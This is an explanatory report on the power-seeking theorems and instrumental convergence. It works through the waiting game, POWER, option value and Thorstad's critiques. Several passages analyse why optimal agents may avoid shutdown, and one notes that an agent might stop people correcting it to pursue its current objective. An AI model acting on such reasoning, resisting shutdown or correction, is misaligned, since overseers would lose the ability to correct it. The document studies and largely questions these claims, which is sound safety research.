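# Do agents seek power mainly before they know their task? The theory, the evidence, and what it means for giving AI systems free time

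## What do "power", "reward" and "free time" mean here?

Power, in the everyday sense, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money, good health and a large number of acquaintances are all forms of it. A student who does not yet know what career she will follow benefits from saving money, meeting people and studying subjects that many professions use, because these will help her whichever career she chooses. Once she decides to become a baker, she spends her savings on an oven and a lease, her contacts become suppliers and customers, and she can no longer pursue most of the other careers she might have chosen.

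Researchers who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether artificial agents would behave similarly. Many of them expect capable agents to seek power, because agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources. This claim is called instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom with its most prominent statements and classes most of the proposed steps as forms of power. The student's case suggests that timing also matters. If agents gather power mainly while they do not know their goal, and use it up once they do, then the hours to limit are those when an AI system has no settled task.

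The comparison with the student needs some care because an agent can gather power before spending it even when it knows its goal. Edouard Harris, who has run experiments on power in simulated mazes, uses a similar example of a person who does not know her goal and collects money, contacts and knowledge in the meantime. But in a later comment he also imagines a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips, which first accumulates power and then spends it. That machine knows its goal from the start, so we need to distinguish gathering power early from not knowing the goal.

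### States, rewards and policies

Most of the theory uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions and transition rules in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the state is everything on the screen, the actions are the directions the player can move, and the rules of the game determine what can happen next, regardless of how the player reached that state.

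A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. In Pac-Man the reward is usually the score, but we could keep the same ghosts and walls and use any other reward function, including one that rewards the player for sitting in a corner. Because the world and the task are separate parts of the model, we can ask which states are good for many tasks.

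The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, so at γ = 1/2 a reward one step away counts for half and a reward two steps away counts for a quarter. An agent with γ near 0 gives little weight to rewards beyond its next move, and agents become more far-sighted as γ approaches 1.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The value of a policy at state s, for a reward function R, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts at s and follows the policy. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value any policy achieves from s, and an optimal policy is one that achieves it. An informed agent knows its reward function and acts on it, while an uninformed agent does not yet know its reward function but expects to learn it.

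### POWER and the waiting game

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the everyday idea of power into a number. They treat each reward function as one possible goal. The optimal value of a state then measures how well an agent could achieve that goal from there, and an average over many reward functions measures how well it could achieve goals in general. They write their measure in capitals:

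POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions R drawn from a chosen probability distribution. For each R, we take the optimal value V*(s) and subtract R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already there and can't control it. This leaves the best achievable future reward. As γ approaches 1, this total can grow without limit because rewards far in the future count almost fully. The discounted weights of all future steps sum to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, turns the total into an average reward per step.

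The waiting game is an MDP with five states, small enough to work out by hand. The agent begins at "start" and can go to either "candy" or "wait". From "wait" it can go to "chocolate" or "hug". It cannot stay at "start" or "wait", and it cannot go back. "Candy", "chocolate" and "hug" are final, meaning that once the agent reaches one, it stays there and collects the same reward at every step. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

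The best of n such draws averages n/(n + 1). A far-sighted agent will spend nearly all of its future in a final state, so its POWER depends on how many it can still choose from. POWER is 3/4 at start, where there are three, and 2/3 at wait, where there are two. In a final state the agent has no choice left, so POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw.

These figures hold at any discount rate for wait and the final states. At start, POWER is exactly 2/3 + γ²/12. A very short-sighted agent (γ near 0) compares only the rewards at candy and wait, so it has two options and a POWER of about 2/3. As γ approaches 1, the choice between chocolate and hug matters more, and POWER rises towards 3/4.

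Going to wait lowers the agent's POWER from 3/4 to 2/3, because it can no longer reach the candy, and going to candy lowers it to 1/2. Turner and colleagues therefore define power-seeking by comparing actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. By this definition, an agent that goes to wait seeks power relative to one that takes the candy, even though its own POWER falls.

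POWER measures how good a state is to be in at the moment an agent learns its reward function. This is because V*(s) is what the best policy *for R* earns, and the formula averages over reward functions only after that. The 3/4 at start is therefore the average result of an agent that learns its reward function before its first move. An agent that never learned it would average 1/2 per step along any route, since every state has the same expected reward.

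POWER differs from the everyday notion of power partly because it depends on the distribution over reward functions. If candy is certain to give a reward of 1 and everything else a reward of 0, then candy has a POWER of 1 and wait has a POWER of 0. POWER also assumes that the agent acts optimally. As Turner and colleagues point out, there is a policy by which any given reader picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They offer a variant for agents with limited knowledge, which replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows.

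Thorstad (2026) raises a more serious difference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent with a great deal of POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, which might be to help humanity or to drink green tea. The definition doesn't mention other people or control over them. That seems right, so a result about POWER needs a further argument before it can support a warning about AI systems taking control from humans.

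### Empowerment

An older measure, empowerment, leaves out reward. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors later observe, which is the most information, in bits, that the actions could transmit to those observations. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Over two steps of the waiting game, empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, at start, 1 bit at wait and 0 bits in any final state. It measures only potential influence, so an agent can compute it without carrying out any of the actions it considers.

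Empowerment and POWER rank the states of the waiting game in the same order, but in other environments they can rank states differently. Empowerment is calculated over a fixed number of future steps, whereas POWER uses a discount rate. Turner and colleagues give an example in which a state's empowerment keeps changing as the number of steps alternates between odd and even.

Leaving goals out of the empowerment measure has larger effects. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can assist a person in one of two ways. It can let her flip any of seven switches but block every route to the four outcomes she might want, or it can freeze the switches and open the routes. Over three steps, her empowerment is 9 bits with the switches working and about 3.7 bits with the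 routes open. Yet she can attain her goal, whichever of the four it is, only with the routes open.

POWER would rank the two arrangements the other way round if the distribution put reward only on the four outcomes. If the distribution also put reward on the positions of the switches, the switchboard would gain POWER too. So POWER avoids the mistake only when whoever chooses the distribution has a fair idea of which differences in the world could matter to someone.

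### Who does not know the task?

The phrase "before the agent learns its task" can describe three quite different situations.

In one of them, the agent itself is uncertain about its task and expects to be told. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models an assistant that sees the whole state of the world but does not know its reward function. A human knows the reward function and reveals it at some later step. Until then, the assistant has only a probability distribution over the possible reward functions and cannot learn more. The paper's examples are an Uber driver without a passenger, who does not know where the next trip will go, and an empty restaurant, whose staff do not know what the first guests will order. The driver can move to a spot close to many likely passengers. This agent is uninformed in the strict sense, and its ignorance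 can change what it does, because keeping options open is useful to an agent that will have to choose later.

In another situation, the agent knows its goal but an observer does not. Tarsney asks what one can predict about an agent while totally ignorant of its final goals. He represents that ignorance by giving the agent a randomly generated utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes, which plays the role of the reward function), though the agent itself is certain of what it wants. Turner and colleagues likewise introduce their distribution as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". They have in mind people who expect to deploy a system without knowing exactly which rewards shaped it, or who want to reason about systems that don't exist yet.

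The two situations are easy to confuse because the same formula covers both. It averages over reward functions without specifying whose uncertainty the average represents. Thorstad's exposition of the power-seeking theorems (proofs that, in certain environments, most reward functions favour keeping options open) switches between interpretations. He first attributes the beliefs about reward to the agents, then refers to beliefs that "we might have", and soon returns to the agent's beliefs. This does not affect his proofs or criticisms.

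Confusing the onlookers' ignorance of the reward function with the agent's own can lead to wrong predictions about behaviour, though. Suppose that candy is the best state for a far-sighted agent in the waiting game. An agent that knows its reward function takes the candy at once, even if onlookers don't know why. An agent that expects to learn its reward function at the next step has a reason to move to the wait state, and will find out too late that it should have taken the candy. If the theorems concern the onlookers' ignorance, they do not by themselves show that an agent's own ignorance makes it gather options.

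The last situation arises in training. A neural network at the start of training may have no goals yet. If it has none, there is no agent with beliefs about which reward function it will turn out to have, and saying that it "does not know its task" is a figure of speech. The reward function is the goal in an MDP, but in training, reward is a signal that changes the system. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn in a footnote to their 2022 paper on side effects that treating reward functions as goals can mislead, since reward in training reinforces whatever computation led to it. A system could end training with goals that differ from the reward function, and it may never learn what that function was. An argument about uninformed agents therefore does not carry over to systems in training without some account of how goals form.

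### Free time before and after a task

In this report, free time means a period in which an AI system can act or compute with no current instruction, deadline or supervision. Supervision is a separate condition because a system can be monitored or unmonitored whether or not it has a task. A language model that runs only when a user sends it a request has little free time, while an agent left running overnight may have hours of it.

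Some free time comes before a task, like the driver's wait for a passenger. The system has nothing to do yet, but if it expects an assignment, it is an uninformed agent and can prepare. Other free time comes after a task, as when a system has until morning to repair a program and finishes at midnight. That system knew its task, so ignorance of that task can't explain what it does with the remaining hours.

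Time left over after a task is the harder of the two to model, because an agent in an MDP never finishes anything. An agent that has reached candy goes on collecting the same reward forever. To model a completed job, we have to specify what rewards follow it, and that choice changes the agent's incentives. If every state then gives the same reward, all policies are equally good, and the theory gives no reason to expect the agent either to stay idle or to acquire power. If checking the repair more thoroughly still earns a little reward, more computing power remains useful to the agent until morning. And if the agent expects another assignment, the time left over from one task is also time before the next, as it is for a driver who has just dropped off a passenger.

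## Why would an agent that does not yet know its task gather options?

A driver who has just dropped off a passenger does not know where her next trip will go, but she expects to find out soon. What she does while she waits affects both how much she earns or spends in the meantime and how well placed she is when the request comes in. Turner and colleagues combine these two effects in one equation in their 2022 paper on side effects, and under a simple assumption only her position matters.

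### What the agent maximises while it waits

Suppose an agent starts at state s₀, will learn its reward function R at step t, and can find out nothing about it sooner. Until then it has to follow a policy that does not depend on R. From step t onwards it knows R and follows an optimal policy, which is worth V*(s_t) from whatever state s_t it has reached. Its expected total reward is

E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γ^(t−1) R(s_(t−1))] + γ^t · E[V*(s_t)]

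The averages are over the possible reward functions and any randomness in the transitions. Because the agent chooses its early moves without knowing R, it can plan them using only each state's mean reward across those functions.

Now suppose that every state has the same mean reward, as in the waiting game, where it is 1/2. The agent then expects 1/2 at each step before t whatever it does, so the early rewards cannot affect its choice. That leaves the value of the state it occupies at step t. Rearranging the definition of POWER gives the average optimal value of a state s:

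E[V*(s)] = mean reward of s + (γ/(1 − γ)) · POWER(s)

The mean reward is again the same everywhere, and γ/(1 − γ) is a fixed number. The agent therefore does best by being in the reachable state with the highest POWER at step t. If chance affects where it ends up, it does best by maximising expected POWER.

Even when all states have the same mean reward, some will turn out much better than others, and the agent cannot tell in advance which.

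Only POWER at step t counts here, so an agent that knows when its task will arrive can do as it likes until shortly before then. A restaurant that opens at noon can have an empty kitchen at nine, but if customers might walk in at any time, the kitchen has to be ready all day. Likewise, an AI system on call would have more reason to hold on to options throughout its free time than one that receives its work on a fixed schedule.

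Harris introduces POWER by describing an agent that knows it will have a goal but not which one. His maps of POWER in small mazes show where such an agent should stand. For a short-sighted agent, POWER is lowest at dead ends, higher in corridors and highest at junctions. For a far-sighted agent, it concentrates near the centre of the maze, from which every cell is at most seven steps away. Harris calculated these maps by drawing reward functions at random and finding the optimal policy for each. He did not test whether an agent that doesn't know its goal would move to these positions.

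Turner himself made this connection in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Discussing uncertainty about what one's goal should be, he said "this is kind of power, as I formalized it". He credited the researcher Vanessa Kosoy with the broader idea that power is a form of robustness against uncertainty, and named uncertainty about the objective as another possible source of power-seeking.

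### Three agents in the waiting game

In the waiting game we can change the moment at which the agent learns its reward function and leave everything else alone. For far-sighted agents the results are:

| When the agent learns its reward function | First move | Average reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before its first move | Wait for 2/3 of reward functions, candy for 1/3 | 3/4 |
| After its first move | Always wait | 2/3 |
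| Never | Indifferent | 1/2 |

The agent that learns its reward function after its first move chooses to wait, because POWER is 2/3 at wait and only 1/2 at candy. This is a mistake for the one reward function in three that makes candy the best final state. The agent that knows its reward function from the start avoids this mistake by waiting only when chocolate or hug is best.

The agent that never learns is the most ignorant of the three, but it has no preference for options. It could go to wait and then choose between chocolate and hug, but it would have nothing to base the choice on. Ignorance alone therefore does not make an agent gather options; the agent also has to expect to learn something that will help it choose among them.

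The agent also has to learn its reward function while it can still choose between final states. If it learns it only after its second move, it is already stuck in a final state, and every final state has a POWER of 1/2. Its first move is therefore as arbitrary as that of the agent that never learns its reward function.

Telling the agent its reward function before its first move, rather than just after, makes a modest difference here. It changes that move in one case out of three, and otherwise the agent still waits. The difference is larger for less patient agents. At γ = 1/2, the agent that learns after its first move still always waits, while the informed agent waits for only about 58% of reward functions (1/2 + γ/6).

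### Older results from economics

Economists reached the same conclusion in the 1970s while studying irreversible decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness when its future value is uncertain. A small example with made-up numbers shows their reasoning.

Suppose a planner can build a permanent dam in a valley, which would bring in 10 a year. Left wild, the valley is worth either 0 or 18 a year with equal probability, or 9 on average. She is planning for two years, so building now yields 20. If she will never learn what the valley is worth, leaving it wild for the first year and building in the second yields 19 on average, so she should build now. But if she will learn its value before the second year, she can keep it wild if it is worth 18 and build if it is worth 0. The second year then yields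 14 on average, which brings the total to 23, so she should wait.

The prospect of learning raises the value of leaving the valley alone by 4, an increase that economists call quasi-option value. The planner finds it by adding up averages, so it does not depend on caution or a dislike of risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied the same problem using a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often. In the valley example, that planner compares 9 with 10 and builds the dam.

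Both results concern a choice between building and not building, or benefits that rise in proportion to the amount built. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, asked whether the conclusion still holds when the decision-maker can build any amount and benefits are not proportional. In one of their cases, a firm buys capital before it knows the price of its product and hires labour afterwards. The prospect of learning the price can lead the firm to buy either less capital or more, depending on its returns to scale and how easily it can substitute labour for capital. Earlier economists thought the conclusion failed in such cases. Narain and colleagues argue that it holds if flexibility is defined less restrictively, and that true exceptions are rare. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* found one exception, which occurs when decision-makers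 are very unwilling to let their consumption vary from one period to the next.

The example of the firm matters for AI because it separates two kinds of behaviour that "keeping options open" can describe. Arrow and Fisher's planner keeps her options open by leaving things alone, while the student who saves money and the driver who moves closer to likely passengers have to act. The equation for an uninformed agent covers both, because it depends only on the POWER of the state the agent occupies when the task arrives. The agent will do nothing if that leaves it in the best state within reach, and will acquire things only if doing so leads to a better one.

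The closest relative of POWER comes from the theory of choice. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose between menus, knowing that they will later pick one item from the menu they chose. Ahn and Sarver (2013) illustrate the idea with a diner who is unsure whether she will want salad or steak and so prefers a menu with both. If she were certain to want steak, adding salad would be worth nothing to her. Kreps defined a preference for flexibility as one in which a menu is at least as good as any part of it, and in which two menus combined may be strictly better than either alone. He showed that people whose preferences meet his conditions choose as if they were unsure of their own future tastes and valued each menu by

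E[value of the best item on the menu, given the taste she turns out to have]

The average optimal value of a state has the same form. The items on the menu are the courses of action open from that state, and the tastes are the reward functions. Kreps reasoned in the opposite direction from Turner and colleagues. He began with a preference for larger menus and showed that uncertainty about tastes could explain it. This does not show that everyone who prefers larger menus is uncertain. His model also had only one later choice. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends it to people who consume something now and keep the rest for later, as savers do, which makes them more like an agent in an MDP.

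### The delayed-specification game

Turner and colleagues generalised the calculation for a known step t to their model of an assistant that has to wait for a human to reveal the reward function. The human does so in a single message at a random step, and the timing does not depend on anything the assistant has done. They call this a delayed-specification game, and their main theorem gives the assistant's expected reward, scaled by 1 − γ, as the sum of two parts:

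- (1 − γ) times the expected discounted mean reward of the states it visits up to and including the step of the message;
- the expected value of γ^(t+1) · POWER(s_t), where t is the step of the message.

When mean rewards differ between states, the assistant has to trade off mean reward against POWER. It might pass up a state with more POWER to stay in one with a higher mean reward. The trade-off disappears in extreme cases. If all states have the same POWER, only mean reward matters, and the same is true in the limit as the message arrives later and later. If the assistant is perfectly patient (γ = 1), the rewards it collects before the message are negligible compared with those after it, so it maximises POWER even if mean rewards differ.

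Their other main result covers an assistant that has the same probability p of receiving the message at each step, like a driver who might get a request at any minute. Planning under uncertainty of this kind is usually very hard to compute, because an agent has to keep track of everything it might learn. Here Turner and colleagues showed that the assistant can treat the wait as an ordinary MDP with a substitute reward for each state:

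(1 − p) · mean reward + p · average optimal value

and with (1 − p)γ as its discount rate. The more likely the message is at each step, the more the assistant cares about being ready for it. The drop in the discount rate came as a surprise, according to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but it has a simple explanation. A plan for what to do ten steps into the wait is only useful if the wait lasts that long.

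The experiments that accompany the theorems test something narrower. Turner and colleagues used two small gridworlds in which an agent earns reward for standing on a goal square. In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner and never be able to get it out. In Damage, it can bump into a person who is pacing. One agent maximised only the goal reward. Another also received a penalty whenever an action changed its ability to achieve randomly generated goals, a method called attainable utility preservation. At step 10, the researchers assigned a new reward function and scored each agent on what it had collected by then plus the best it could still achieve.

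They repeated this for 1,000 random reward functions. In Options, the penalised agent scored higher for 780 of them, by an average of 15.6 points out of a possible 250. In Damage, it scored higher for only 493, with an average advantage of 1.2 and a median slightly below zero. The researchers did not know why the two worlds differed. In both worlds, the penalised agent did far better when the new reward function punished the side effect, and only slightly worse when it rewarded the side effect.

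An agent that avoids closing off options can be better placed for a later change of task, as it clearly was in Options. But neither agent was waiting to learn its reward function, and neither tried to maximise POWER. The researchers also tried a penalty that rose when the agent gained abilities and fell when it lost them. Before step 10, that agent behaved the same as the one with the original penalty, so we can't attribute the good scores to a drive for POWER. The claim that uninformed agents seek POWER rests on the proof.

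### Where the argument weakens

The proof holds under its assumptions, but in practice gathering options may take time or resources, and the agent may already have a good idea of its task or be able to ask what the task is.

Suppose that in the waiting game the agent must give up some reward, once, to enter the wait state. In return, it expects 2/3 instead of 1/2 at every step after it learns its reward function. The most it should give up is the value of this gain discounted back to the moment of the sacrifice, which is γ/(6(1 − γ)). That is only about 0.17 for an impatient agent with γ = 0.5, but 1.5 for a patient one with γ = 0.9, which is more than the largest reward possible in a single step. If the patient agent has only a one-in-ten chance of learning its reward function on arrival, and otherwise learns it too late, the most it should give up drops from 1.5 to 0.15.

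*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the corresponding rule for a firm deciding when to make an irreversible investment. The firm should invest once the cost of waiting longer exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain. An agent that does not yet know its task can reach the same point, where it may do better to commit to something that will probably turn out well than to keep preparing for every possibility.

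Each further option also tends to be worth less than the one before. With independent rewards between 0 and 1, a second final state raises the expected best reward by 1/6, a third by 1/12 and a tenth by 1/110. Even a small fixed penalty for each new option will eventually make the agent stop gathering them. This levelling off depends on reward having a ceiling, though. Turner and colleagues describe the worry about an agent that values paperclips and can turn each additional unit of energy or material into more of them. If most tasks an agent might receive are like that, additional resources could remain as useful as the first.

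An agent with free time can gain options without putting off any work, and that delay is usually a large part of the reason not to gain them. In the AXRP interview, Turner imagines an agent that can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place, and that could spend one step on an upgrade to reach that place as well. For most destinations, an agent that knows where it wants to go will skip the upgrade because it would cause a delay. But if the agent will learn its destination only after that step, the upgrade delays nothing, and the agent has a reason to take it in case it has to go to that place.

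Deadlines limit what the agent can gain. If the waiting game stops after a fixed number of steps and rewards are not discounted, each step after the agent learns its reward function is worth an extra 1/6. With a charge of 1/2, the agent breaks even after three such steps and comes out ahead only with four or more. A task that arrives very soon also limits the gain, because the agent can then reach only nearby states.

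A narrow range of expected tasks can reverse the result. If a far-sighted agent knows that candy gives a reward of 0.7 per step and is unsure only about chocolate and hug, it will take the candy, because 0.7 is more than the 2/3 it expects from waiting. This still maximises POWER, since candy's POWER is 0.7 under these beliefs, but it locks the agent into a single state. And if chocolate and hug are certain to have the same reward, having both available is worth no more than having one. Money or computing power could be sensible preparation for a general-purpose assistant that might be asked to do almost anything, but a system that expects its next job to be repairing another program would gain more from keeping its test environment in order. An agent may also fail to foresee a task, in which case it has no reason to keep an option open for it. Ahn and Sarver work out when a person's choices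 show that she has overlooked a taste she later turns out to have.

Finally, Turner and colleagues assume that the assistant can't learn its reward function early. If it can ask, it may not need to keep as many options open. In the waiting game, learning the reward function before the first move raises a far-sighted agent's average reward from 2/3 to 3/4, so an answer is worth up to 1/12 per step. For a third of reward functions, an agent that knows its reward function goes straight to the candy. But asking helps only if somebody knows the answer. The human in the delayed-specification game knows the reward function from the start, while nobody can tell the Uber driver where a passenger who hasn't opened the app yet will want to go. An AI system that is idle because its operators haven't decided what to do next is in the same position as the driver.

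The message must also be able to reach the agent. It always does in the game, but Turner and colleagues note that a real agent might wander too far away for people to correct it, or might stop them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective. An agent that wants to learn its task has a reason to stay within reach. If no message could reach the wait state, going there would be worth no more than taking the candy.

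## Do the power-seeking theorems describe the agent's ignorance or ours?

An agent that expects to learn its reward function has a reason to seek POWER while it waits. The best-known theorems about power-seeking, which Turner and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, make a different point, because the agent in them already knows its reward function.

### Counting reward functions

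Suppose one final state in the waiting game gives a far-sighted agent 0.9 per step, another 0.5 and another 0.2, but we don't know which is which. There are six ways to assign the numbers. In two, candy gets the 0.9, so the agent takes the candy. In the other four, chocolate or hug gets it, so the agent goes to wait. Any three different numbers would give the same count, so we don't need to assume that rewards follow a uniform distribution.

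Turner and colleagues prove their results by swapping rewards between states. If a reward function makes candy the best final state, swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate makes chocolate the best, so the agent goes to wait. Two different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favours candy has its own partner that favours waiting. The reward functions that favour candy therefore can't outnumber those that favour waiting. Some reward functions that favour waiting also have no partner that favours candy. If hug is the best final state, it is still the best after the swap, so the agent waits in both cases.

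A reward function's orbit is the full set of its rearranged versions. The paper compares the count to a vote, in which each version counts as one vote for the action it makes optimal. "Most reward functions favour this action" means that the action gets at least as many votes as the alternative in every orbit. It might only tie, unless it also leads to some worthwhile option that has no counterpart under the alternative.

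### Which environments qualify

To apply this argument beyond the waiting game, we need a way to compare options. For each policy, Turner and colleagues record how often an agent starting in a given state would visit each state, with later visits discounted. The records for all policies represent the agent's options from that starting state. One state has at least as many options as another if swapping the labels of some states turns every record from the second into a record from the first.

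Their main example has two rooms and a shutdown state. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of two places. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one and must leave the other each time it visits. With independent rewards between 0 and 1, a far-sighted agent has a POWER of 2/3 in the right-hand room, 7/12 in the left-hand room and 1/2 after shutdown.

Turner and colleagues prove two results for options that match up like this, and both hold at every discount rate. The state with more options has more POWER under most reward distributions, and the action that keeps more options open is optimal for most reward functions. The second result also requires that the agent can't reach either region by any other first move.

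The waiting game doesn't meet these conditions. An agent that takes the candy goes straight to its final state, while an agent that wants chocolate has to pass through wait, and no relabelling turns one route into the other. This matters for impatient agents. Suppose γ = 1/2 and the five states have rewards of 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1 in some order. Candy is the better choice in 70 of the 120 possible orders, and waiting is better in the other 50. Nearly every state is good, so the agent mainly needs to avoid a bad one. Half of the weight on its future rewards falls on its next state, so by going to wait it risks a poor reward there as well as in its final state.

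For a far-sighted agent this difficulty disappears. At γ = 1, the agent maximizes its average reward per step, which depends only on where it ends up, whether that is a single state or a loop it repeats forever. If one set of endings contains a relabelled copy of another, most reward functions make it optimal to finish in the larger set. Waiting leads to two endings and candy to only one, so waiting is now optimal in 80 of the 120 orders.

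The result about shutdown follows from this. Programmers often represent shutdown as a single final state. If a far-sighted agent could instead settle in any of 99 other states, and all the rewards are different, shutdown is the best ending in only one in a hundred arrangements of those rewards. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings available. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

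Turner and colleagues note that a robot that could idle in the centre of a room will usually end up somewhere else, but may still cross the centre on its way. It avoids shutdown altogether only because it couldn't leave that state again. They also conjecture, without proof, that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

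### Who knows the reward function?

In all these results, the agent follows a policy that is optimal for one particular reward function. The agent doesn't find out partway through what that function is, so any uncertainty about it is the onlooker's.

The proofs don't depend on the onlooker's ignorance either. Turner and colleagues point out that their results still apply when we know exactly which reward function the agent will optimise. Suppose we know that an agent likes candy best. Most rearrangements of its reward function still favour waiting, but we learn nothing from this about what the agent will do, because we already know that it will take the candy.

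Our ignorance matters when someone turns the count into a prediction. To say that an unknown agent will probably wait, we have to treat the rearranged reward functions as roughly equally likely. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, considers both readings. On what he calls the internal reading, the theorems describe how an agent behaves given its own beliefs about its reward. But such an agent maximises expected reward under those beliefs, which already include any possibility that its rewards are arranged differently. The number of arrangements therefore gives it no further reason to act. For example, an agent that is almost sure candy is best will take the candy, even though four of the six arrangements favour waiting.

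On the external reading, designers or the environment could easily have given the agent a rearranged reward function. This reading makes sense of the theorems, but it needs evidence about how designers choose rewards and what agents learn from them.

The theorems therefore show that most informed agents keep their options open at certain forks, not that ignorance makes an agent seek power.

### College or trade school

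The two kinds of agent can even make opposite choices in the same environment. An example appears in Turner's 2019 correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, which he published after the researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy found a problem with his interpretation of an earlier theorem. That theorem related the chance that a set of paths is optimal to the POWER those paths contribute. But their contribution already depended on that chance, so using the theorem to predict behaviour required knowing the answer in advance.

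Suppose you can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career or to college. The careers have independent rewards between 0 and 1, and the schools have no reward. For a far-sighted agent, trade school has a POWER of 3/4 because all three careers are still available, while college has a POWER of 2/3.

Yet an informed agent goes straight to college for two out of three reward functions. If its best career requires college, going to trade school first would delay that career, so the agent gives up options it would never use.

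An agent that learns which career it wants only after choosing a school always goes to trade school if it is reasonably patient (γ above about 0.82). Two times out of three, this turns out to take a step longer than necessary, but the rest of the time, choosing differently would have lost the agent its best career. So in this environment, not knowing the reward function does lead to more power-seeking. The prediction that most informed agents take the action with more POWER also fails here. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues report the same POWER values and probabilities for an abstract version of the problem, to show that it isn't true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER.

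A small change to the waiting game makes POWER an even worse guide to behaviour. Suppose the agent can stay at start for as long as it likes. Start now has more POWER than any other state, 4/5 for a far-sighted agent, because the agent can settle in any of four states from there, including start itself. But staying forever is best only for the quarter of reward functions that give start the highest reward of the four. For the rest, the agent leaves immediately. The counting argument predicts this, because staying gives one possible ending and leaving gives three.

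In the discussion below the 2019 post, Turner added that his theorems assume an agent that can work out the optimal policy for its reward function. He agreed that gaining power is a good rule of thumb for agents that can plan only a few steps ahead. Such an agent may know exactly what it wants and still collect options because it can't yet see how to achieve it, so telling it its goal would not remove this reason to gain power.

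### Agents that don't optimise

Few real systems find optimal policies, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the argument doesn't depend on optimality. They consider any procedure that turns a list of parameters, such as the reward for each state, into a choice. The procedure is retargetable if rearranging the parameters can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If each parameter setting that leads to the smaller set can be paired with a different rearrangement that leads to the larger one, at least half of the settings lead to the larger set. If each can be matched with several such rearrangements, and no two settings share any, the majority grows with the number of rearrangements.

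The theorem covers some odd decision-makers. In the waiting game, an agent that always heads for the worst final state goes to wait in four of the six arrangements, because the worst reward is on chocolate or hug in four of them. An optimal agent also goes to wait in four. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that takes the candy whatever its rewards are, because that agent is not retargetable.

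Turner and Tadepalli speculate that advanced training could also be retargetable, because different reward settings would train different internal goals into a system. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond what they proved. A theorem about retargetability can't establish how a real training process responds when the reward changes, and Turner later argued that trained systems don't optimise reward.

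The tendency also depends on what goals assign value to. So far, each goal has assigned a reward to every state. Turner found that the tendency disappears if goals can instead assign any value to each complete history of the agent's actions and observations. The waiting game shows why.

Suppose the agent has two buttons. At start, the left button leads to candy and the right one to wait. At wait, the left button leads to chocolate and the right one to hug. Candy, chocolate and hug are final states, where the buttons do nothing. Two presses give four possible histories, and both left-left and left-right end in candy. A goal over histories can value these two differently, even though the second press has no effect on the world. Since each first press leads to two histories, the best history starts with left for as many goals as it starts with right, and most goals no longer favour waiting.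 The same is true of longer games, and of shutdown if we keep recording button presses after it.

A goal of pressing one dead button rather than another would be strange, but excluding such goals requires an assumption about what agents care about. The theorems make that assumption by assigning rewards to states.

### Do more states mean more reasons?

Thorstad makes a related point with a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which a large network of harmless states replaces the single shutdown state. In Dreamland the agent does things like count sheep, and it can move freely between states but can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and most reward functions will favour going in.

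We can do the same in a small example. Suppose candy comes in three colours, and the agent picks a colour after choosing candy. There are now five final states, three of them candy, so a far-sighted agent takes the candy for 3/5 of reward functions instead of 1/3. But if the agent doesn't care about colour, the figure goes back to 1/3.

Thorstad poses a dilemma about whether agents would enter Dreamland. If they would, we have a simple way to make them harmless. If they would stay out because they see that its states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents value, and we shouldn't conclude that they resist shutdown just because it is a single state. The second answer seems much more plausible, and it weakens the theorems as predictions about AI systems. The theorems would still apply to agents that care about many differences in the outside world and few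 between ways of being shut down, but whether AI systems are like that depends on their goals.

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad questions whether an agent could easily have had a rearranged reward function. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he was simply lucky to avoid those values. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 to the options, most rearrangements favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

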